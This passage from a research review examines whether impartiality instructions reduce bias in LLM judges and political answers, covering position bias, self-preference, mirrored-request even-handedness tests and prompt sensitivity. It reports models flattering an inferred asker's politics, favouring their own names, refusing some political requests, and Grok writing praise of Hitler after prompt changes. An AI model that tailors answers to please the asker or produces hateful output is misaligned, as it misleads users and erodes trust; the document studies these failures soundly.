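With the full prompt, Claude-v1 gained one question out of 80, GPT-3.5 gained six and GPT-4 gained two, and some of that may be due to the explanation. Claude-v1 also broke the rule against favouring names. When the researchers swapped the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", it no longer favoured the first answer, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

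This was a hard test because the paired answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. Order matters less when the answers differ more in quality. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers swapped positions.

### Whether position bias has shrunk

On ordinary comparisons, the best judges now have very little position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far each one's share of verdicts for the first answer was from 0.5. The distance was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

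This average, like the parity gap, can be zero even when many individual verdicts depend on the order. Norman and colleagues measured the flip rates of 16 judges, and the median was 9% on the 2023 MT-Bench questions and 17% on a harder set with objectively correct answers.

Those pairs include many with a clear winner, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2023 table. On close pairs, many verdicts still depend on the order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, each trimmed to about a tenth of its article's length. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts changed with the order of the summaries.

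The favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. The judge favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. A warning not to favour the first option would therefore have named the wrong position in half the layouts.

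The direction of position bias also varies with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 329 pairs of summaries on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed with the order, and in 273 of them it chose the second summary both times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Small models can be even less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B failed to reverse its verdict properly on 76.2% of the 1,120 pairs when the order was swapped.

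Position bias has shrunk greatly for the best judges on typical pairs of answers, but much less on pairs close in quality. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls the bias negligible after measuring 0.04 or less in five judges. But that test gave each judge two identical answers and allowed a tie, and Zheng and colleagues' judges had already passed it in 2023. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

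### What a warning about order adds

Guides still recommend telling the judge not to be influenced by the order of the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, suggests doing this and also judging each pair in both orders. Tests of the instruction itself have had mixed results.

In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, reports tests of different wordings and labels on judges from several companies. Across eight models, the judges chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to "avoid any position biases" increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels, and in one fairly balanced set-up it reduced the share of verdicts for option A to 26.6%.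 Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points. Padolsey gives no margins of error, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the results are a good reason to test a debiasing instruction before relying on it.

A more specific warning did somewhat better in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The standard prompt already told judges to avoid any potential bias. The new prompt named position bias, explained that the order of the answers carries no information about their quality, and asked the judge to reconsider if it leaned towards the first answer by default. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 80.0% to 83.9% for gpt-oss-120b and from 83.7% to 86.4% for Gemma 4, but fell from 87.4% to 85.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

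Specific warnings had a much larger effect on authority bias, the preference for answers with impressive citations. Gemma 4 chose the true answer over a false one with an invented citation 51.0% of the time under the standard prompt, and 74.8% of the time when the prompt included a warning against trusting citations. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 78.8% to 90.6%. This is the best evidence for instructing judges, but the test could not detect overcorrection. Only the false answers had citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have got a perfect score.

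### Judging in both orders

Swapping the order of the candidates removes the effect of position without relying on the judge to follow an instruction. Suppose a judge compares candidates X and Y, and whichever comes first gains 1.0 in log-odds. In the table, a positive number means the judge prefers X.

| X's real advantage | Preference for X when X is first | Preference for X when Y is first | Result if both verdicts must agree | Average preference |
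|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 (chooses X) | −0.8 (chooses Y) | Tie | 0.2 |
| 3.0 | 4.0 (chooses X) | 2.0 (chooses X) | X wins | 3.0 |

In the close case, the judge picks whichever candidate comes first. An employer who ran only one order would get a confident answer that depended on how the files were sorted. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, a candidate wins only by winning in both orders, and any other result is a tie. Averaging the two results instead keeps X's slight advantage.

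The average works for any judge. Let g(X, Y) be the log-odds of choosing X when X comes first, and g(Y, X) the log-odds of choosing Y when Y comes first. The averaged preference for X is

s(X, Y) = ½[g(X, Y) − g(Y, X)]

Swapping X and Y only changes the sign of s, so the result doesn't depend on which candidate the employer lists first. If d is X's real advantage and β is the bonus for coming first, then s = ½[(d + β) − (−d + β)] = d. An instruction that halved β, or overcorrected and made it negative, would leave s unchanged. Repeated runs can average out the remaining random variation.

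Requiring both verdicts to agree can lower accuracy. Soumik tested this rule on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.1 for GPT-4o, because the rule turned some correct verdicts into ties. Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes fewer model calls. This works for ranking chatbots over thousands of comparisons, where the position effects cancel out, but a single job candidate could still lose because of the order.

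### Preferences that survive a swap

Swapping the order of the two options recovers d, but d reflects every feature of the options that influences the judge, including features that shouldn't. Swapping doesn't remove a preference for a certain style, because the style moves with the answer.

Soumik measured models' preference for formatting using pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that produces headings and bullet points. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Swapping the order of the two versions changed these scores by at most 0.06. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five models, so any benefit of the formatting to readers may not fully explain the models'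 preference.

The evidence on length is less consistent. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before Zarei and colleagues trimmed their summaries, and 57% afterwards. To get equal lengths, they needed a program to count words and send drafts back, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the requested length. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges.

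Soumik's results suggest that judges can be biased towards either longer or shorter answers. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the padded one by 0.44 on the same kind of scale, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 0.12. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling judges to penalise unnecessary length, which might help with Llama but could push Claude Sonnet 4 further from neutral.

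A judge may also favour its own work. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers higher win rates than people did, but they had too little data to separate this from real differences in quality. Zarei and colleagues found no such preference in the one model they could test, GPT-OSS-120B, whose summaries won 55.1% of comparisons when it judged them itself and 55.3% when the other three models did.

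### Self-preference and the instruction to be neutral

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, studied a different kind of favouritism, towards a model's own name and anything associated with it. They ran 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, a model received a list of good and bad words and wrote one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word.

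A model accessed directly through its programming interface may have no system prompt telling it which model it is, so the researchers could assign it a true or false identity in one sentence. When GPT-4o was given no identity, its pairings favoured GPT over Gemini 52.7% of the time, which is close to chance. It favoured GPT 94.3% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, but only 0.2% of the time when told it was Gemini.

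The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. In one test, a candidate for a marketing job had praised either GPT or Gemini and dismissed the other. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and the candidate who praised Gemini 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. These differences are small, but the ratings varied so little from run to run that they were systematic. In 20 of 24 tests, the model gave a significantly higher rating to the option that matched its assigned identity. Overall, the ratings favoured the matching option 65.6% of the time.

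Lehr and colleagues repeated six of the rating experiments with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The bias stayed the same in five and fell slightly in the sixth, and the overall rate was 64.9%. In the word task, the instruction had no effect on Gemini's bias and reduced GPT-4o's only slightly. A different sentence in the system prompt, about identity, could reverse a preference almost completely.

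The researchers also take the instruction's failure as evidence that the models weren't just playing a role, since a model playing an unbiased judge should have become less biased. That inference is weak because impartiality instructions often fail against biases that have nothing to do with role-play, such as position bias.

For a deployer, blinding is the more promising remedy. If the prompt doesn't tell the judge which model it is, and the input doesn't name the models being compared, the judge can't favour a model by name. It could still prefer its own style of writing. Both models in the rating experiments are old, and newer ones may respond better to an instruction to be impartial.

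### Scoring rules, examples and written analysis

Clear scoring rules and examples may work better than telling a judge to "be impartial". There is good evidence that both can help, but each has limits when used alone.

Soumik gave judges a rubric with five criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The rubric alone changed their agreement with human verdicts by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and order swapping raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. On LLMBar, the same combination lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

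The form of a scoring rule can matter as much as its content. Padolsey had models rate the same text for sexism on two scales. The average rating was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E.

Examples made judges more consistent in the 2023 experiments. With three sample judgements in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 77.5% of pairs, up from 65.0%, although its agreement with people barely changed. The examples overcorrected GPT-3.5's bias towards the first answer. It had favoured the first answer in 50.0% of pairs and the second in 1.2%, but with the examples those shares became 16.2% and 28.7%.

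Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with can help more, where one exists. When GPT-4 graded solutions to ten maths problems, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 when it had solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference.

Asking a judge to review its verdict also helps. Yin and colleagues had each judge check its first decision for a named bias and then decide again, and results improved in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where the share of consistent verdicts fell from 80.0% to 78.2%.

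Zarei and colleagues tested how two such measures work together. In the first, the judge wrote a separate analysis of each summary before comparing them, and the researchers reused the same analyses in both orders. In the second, the judge could answer "equal". All four versions of the prompt called the model an impartial judge. When the summaries came before the article and neither measure was used, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on individual criteria changed with the order of the summaries 82.2% of the time. The rate was 63.2% with the analyses alone, 61.1% with the "equal" option alone and 36.4% with both. Across all judges and layouts, the two measures together reduced such changes by 44% to 65%.

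Much of that consistency came from the judges picking a winner less often. With both measures in place, they answered "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. An employer comparing two finalists would often be told they were equal and have to choose between them another way.

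## Instructions to be politically even-handed

### Asking for a neutral answer

An instruction to be neutral can change political answers in ways that readers notice. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers and collected 180,126 judgements of the answers' slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

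Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives OpenAI's o3 an average slant of −0.17, where negative means a lean towards the Democrats. Readers saw that lean on 27 topics and no lean on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was close to neutral, at −0.02, but readers saw a Democratic lean on six topics and a Republican lean on three.

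The researchers also ran the models with an instruction to take a neutral stance. Readers saw significantly less slant in the new answers, and the change was clearest among Republicans. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), an account from Stanford's business school, reports that readers also trusted the neutral answers more. Without the instruction, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because execution allows no second chance, and left out victims' families and deterrence. A Google model's neutral answer included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states remain divided.

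This is better evidence for an impartiality instruction than most hiring studies provide, because the researchers compared answers with and without it. But the neutral answers also contained more words like "balance" and "complex", so some of the improvement may come from hedging. Hedging is reasonable when a user asks whether to keep the death penalty, but not when a user wants a speech in favour of keeping it. Hall also warned that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo, and that a company may have to accept that readers will perceive a slant on some matters of fact or principle.

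The instruction worked here on the style and coverage of a short text, which a model can easily change. In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, a similar instruction barely affected models' preference for their own names.

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model. Hall hopes models can eventually replace the readers, but said in 2025 that they could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Most of the larger tests of political bias nevertheless use models as graders.

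### Mirrored requests

Anthropic tests even-handedness with mirrored requests, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses in three ways:

- **Even-handedness** is whether both requests got equally helpful responses. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
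- **Opposing perspectives** is whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example with caveats.
- **Refusals** are responses that decline the task.

Anthropic published these results for even-handedness in November 2025:

| Model | Tested with a system prompt? | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
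| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of responses, but refused 5% of requests, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

Anthropic's system prompt has instructions for Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. The table does not show how much difference this prompt makes, because both Claude models had it. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports political even-handedness results only with the prompt, so the prompt's effect on the score is unknown. But a system prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score, since Gemini had none and scored highest, while Llama had one and scored lowest.

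Part of Claude's score presumably comes from character training, which Anthropic has used since early 2024. The company writes down traits it wants the model to have, then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that are closer to them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to acknowledge the importance of traditional values alongside progressive ones. Unlike a system prompt, this training can still affect Claude's answers when a deployer changes or removes the prompt.

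Developers who train a model towards written traits must still decide what even-handedness requires. One trait Anthropic trains for is declining to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". But Anthropic also wants Claude to make each side's case in a way that side would recognise and support. These aims conflict when a user asks for a persuasive essay. A model could treat both sides equally by refusing both essays or by writing both.

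### How far to trust the grader

As a check, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the responses. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

These agreement rates are less impressive when most pairs pass, because two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since they may share errors that people don't make.

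The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only noted that the issue is complex and disputed, without doing what the user had asked. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade. Anyone evaluating a neutrality instruction needs to decide first whether such a response should pass. If the instruction makes a model more evasive, a grader as lenient as GPT-5 could record an improvement where a stricter one would record a decline.

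### Emotionally charged questions

OpenAI's 2025 test varies the slant of the question. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about the Mexican border is what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins with the claim that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the responses from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

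The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions. When they were biased on charged ones, they usually presented opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's emotional language. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones in every family of models that OpenAI tested. The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors' and were less affected by charged questions. Even the reference responses that OpenAI wrote as examples of good answers did not score zero, so a small positive score isn't necessarily a fault.

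These models least needed instructions to be even-handed when questions were calmly worded. If a deployer tests an instruction on such questions, it may appear to work perfectly because the model would have given a balanced answer anyway.

### System prompts that assign a position

A system prompt that tells a model what to believe can shift its political answers very far. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 descriptions of political characters, such as a revolutionary economic leftist and a hardline social authoritarian, each phrased as "You believe...". They gave seven models a 70-item questionnaire ten times under each description and ten times under an ordinary prompt, which produced 63,700 responses. For each item, the models had to choose one of five labels, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

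To compare influences on the answers, the researchers calculated what share of the variance each one explained:

η² = variance explained by the factor / total variance

The assigned character explained 88% of the variance on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. Under the most authoritarian character description, the seven models' average score fell from about 56 to about 6 on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), and every model crossed the midpoint.

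The figures depend partly on the personas, which the researchers designed to span the political range, and partly on what the researchers held constant. Bućan and colleagues cite another audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. Neither result shows whether prompts or models matter more in general.

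An instruction to be neutral is much less specific than an instruction to answer as a hardline authoritarian, who has an obvious answer to most of the 70 items. "Be neutral" might mean choosing the middle label every time, or giving moderate answers that lean sometimes one way and sometimes the other. Without any political instruction, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral label for 81.6% of items and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for 6.4%, so the two models would start from very different behaviour if given the same instruction.

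More forceful wording didn't always have more effect. On economics, five of the seven models gave answers that were less left-wing under the most radical leftist description than under the intermediate one. Bućan and colleagues could not tell whether safety training, the questionnaire or something odd in the prompt caused this.

Lines in a real system prompt can also push a model in a direction that its developer did not intend. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in replies to users of the social network X. xAI publicly blamed an update to the software around the model, which had put outdated instructions back into the prompt for about 16 hours. These included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, they led Grok to prioritize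 engaging users and matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The company had an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than its model, but the explanation is plausible, because an instruction to reflect a post's tone is harmless when the post is friendly but can lead a model to write abuse in an abusive thread.

### Who seems to be asking

A user can shift a model's political answers with a single clause about who they are. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they compared the model's answers with those of Democrats and of Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers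 into the other. The table gives the share of 500 highly partisan questions on which a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats.

| Stated identity of the asker | Closer to Democrats (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI models, the share stayed within 5 percentage points of its value when the asker stated no identity. The average shift in distance was about eight times as large for the conservative as for the progressive.

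Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume the asker leans left when nobody states an identity. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. When asked what this person wanted to hear, they picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. On this account, part of the left-wing lean in standard audits is sycophancy towards the auditor.

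The evidence fits that account but doesn't establish it. A model's report of what the asker wants to hear may have little to do with how it produced its answers. A model could also take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" as a request to answer in that role, rather than as a statement of who is asking.

The eightfold difference may mostly reflect where the models start. Bućan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they assigned characters to models. The most extreme right-wing economic description moved the models an average of 52 points from their usual position, and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38, yet they ended up closer to the left-wing target. The models started on the left and had further to move to the right, so a larger shift doesn't mean that they follow conservative instructions more readily.

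The starting point could also explain an apparent conflict with OpenAI's finding that charged liberal questions pull answers furthest from neutral. In an invented example, a model's usual answer is at −0.5, where 0 is neutral and negative numbers are left-wing. A liberal cue moves it by −0.2, to −0.7, and a conservative cue moves it by 0.8, to 0.3. The conservative cue moves the answer four times as far, but the liberal cue leaves it further from neutral.

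Whether such shifts count as failures depends on the definition of neutrality. They violate uniform neutrality, which requires the same answer whoever asks, but come close to reflective neutrality, in which the system mirrors each user's leaning. None of the identity prompts included an instruction to be neutral, so it is still unknown how much of the shift such an instruction would prevent.

### What a chatbot remembers about the user

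Users rarely state their party, but a chatbot may have learned a lot about them from earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the effect of this memory in the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races install a browser extension, which sent each question through the users' own accounts twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told which setting had produced it.

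The researchers asked twice with memory off to measure how much answers vary at random. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without exceeded this random variation by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

These effects are statistically significant but tiny, and the analysis is preliminary. They are far smaller than the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel produced, though the two studies differ in almost everything, including their questions, models and measures of slant. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, which a user who sees only one answer could not notice.

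CITP notes that models can often still access a user's full name and approximate location when memory is off, so comparing responses with memory on and off may miss some personalisation that occurs under both settings.

### The language and wording of the request

Political neutrality in one language doesn't guarantee it in another. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request.

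The researchers used the passages for and against as the two ends of a scale. They converted every passage into vectors that represent its meaning and trained a simple classifier to separate the two sides in each cell. They then used the classifier to score the cell's neutral passages between −1 and +1, and called the average score the cell's neutral point. A model whose "neutral" passages about immigration resemble its own arguments for one side would have a neutral point away from 0. Because the model writes both extremes in the same language, the researchers did not need to define left and right for 16 languages.

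Consistent differences between models, languages and topics explained only 12% of the variance in the passages' positions. Language accounted for 62% of that share, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Most of the effect of language depended on the topic, so no language leaned one way throughout, and a single correction for Greek, for example, would help on some topics and hurt on others. Changing models would not remove the pattern, because the models shared much of it. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. However, all the models worked from the same translated phrases, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from the translations.

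The other 88% of the variance was among passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic. The main cause was the prompts, which differed in genre, in how they asked for neutrality and in which aspect of the topic they covered. Random sampling wasn't the main cause, because the variance was divided the same way at temperature 0, which nearly eliminates randomness.

That percentage probably overstates how fragile neutrality is. A news article about climate mitigation should differ from a text on another aspect of climate policy, and the difference isn't necessarily bias. The measurement is also noisy for single passages. The classifier's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between human raters. If the variation within cells is independent, averaging ten passages raises the share of variance due to model, language and topic from 12%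 to about 58% (12 / (12 + 8.8)).

Amayuelas and colleagues also applied Anthropic's method of grading mirrored requests to 12,318 pairs of passages for and against a position. Their grader, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The problem was concentrated in a few topics. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, and the advantage went to the same side in all 11 models. Across this grader and two others, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but all three agreed about which topics were worst. An overall score therefore depends a good deal on the grader, while comparisons between topics are more reliable.

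### Why tests of political bias disagree

Two tests from 2026 give opposite impressions of OpenAI's models. In June the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 was the most slanted, giving only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

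Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) compared six models in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study of the Swedish election led by Chalmers University of Technology, and found that GPT was the most balanced. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 Swedish-language writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. Most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly neutral texts on only nine proposals, and on 50 it wrote only supportive texts.

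Much of the slant in the Post's results came from its system prompt, which had no political content. The prompt limited answers to 30 words, specified ninth-grade language and ruled out a title for "the essay". *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test and removed one feature at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
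|---|---|---|
| The Post's prompt, repeated | about 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without fringe questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one. One example is whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans reject that idea, so a model that argues against it isn't siding with one party over the other.

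A thirty-word answer has little room for both sides of an argument, and a model that has to choose one will reveal any preference it has. A deployer's length limit could therefore undo much of the effect of a neutrality instruction, even though the two instructions appear unrelated.

There were still signs of bias in GPT-5.5. In the replication's last version, two stronger models also graded the answers for preference, and they found at least a slight preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Yet 81.1% of GPT-5.5's answers had presented both sides. An answer can therefore present both sides and still favour one of them, which an instruction to "present both sides" doesn't address.

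The Swedish study instead measured whether a text supports the proposal in the prompt. Support for an aviation tax and support for banning burqas both count as "pro", so the fact that most of Grok's texts were supportive on 50 proposals doesn't by itself indicate a lean to the left or right. The wording of the requests may also have encouraged support. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already suggests a side. This could help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals.

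When the researchers asked for a side, all six models argued against proposals more reliably than for them. GPT took the requested side in 98.0% of texts on why a proposal was a bad idea and 83.3% of texts on why it was a good one. The most neutral model was not the most even-handed by this measure. The difference doesn't favour a party, though, because the proposals came from both left and right.

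To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues averaged the support in each model's texts on a scale from −2 to 2. They then measured the distance from each party's position on 97 proposals:

distance = average of |model's position − party's position|

The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign of moderation. The formula makes such a result likely for any model that writes balanced texts. The parties' positions could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2, so for a model at 0, the distance to a party is the average strength of that party's opinions. Such a model will appear closest to whichever party most often takes a mild position, even if the two have nothing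 else in common.

The Post's and the Swedish researchers' findings about Grok agree more closely on particular subjects. In the Post's test, Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on trans rights. In the Swedish study, it supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act much more strongly than the other models did, with an average position of 1.92 compared with 0.79. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged 1.22 and the other models averaged −0.03. Overall, Grok was almost equally distant from the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, so the overall comparison with parties doesn't show these differences.

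Even on one subject, the writing task could change which side Grok took. When Bruinsma and colleagues requested 77 texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 that gave only arguments in favour, 20 that gave only arguments against and 25 that were neutral. It refused three requests, and most of the remaining texts leaned against the proposal. A deployer who tested Grok with a single gender-related question would have found it supportive, opposed or neutral, depending on whether the test asked for a speech, a letter or a policy brief.

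## Wording, format and length of conversation

Some of the variation in models' hiring decisions, verdicts and political answers comes from weaknesses that affect any instruction, not just instructions to be fair. Even an instruction as simple as "always reply in French" works better or worse depending on its wording, the length of the conversation, the other instructions around it, the version of the model and chance. Impartiality instructions also have weaknesses of their own.

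### Rewording and reformatting

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. Early measurements found large effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options in 53 classification tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between two formats. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

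In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested reworded instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Many tests look for an exact string in the answer or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, so a right answer in an unexpected form can be counted as wrong. They put questions to seven models in 12 templates and had another model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with rigid scoring to 0.005 with the judge. The objection applies to both earlier studies,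 because Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked the probabilities of the valid options, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on most of their tasks.

But an average can stay steady while individual answers change, just as a parity gap can be zero while the flip rate is high. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the questions, so the wording changed the result for the other 14%, although overall accuracy hardly moved. The consistent share was 73% across all six tests and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Rigid scoring is also a less likely explanation for changed results when a screening assistant answers only yes or no, because there are few ways to misread the answer.

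Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured both levels at once. They gave models many versions of each question, with typing errors, stray spaces, added context or paraphrases. If r is the share of versions of a question that the model gets right, then

variance of correctness = variance of r between questions + average of r(1 − r)

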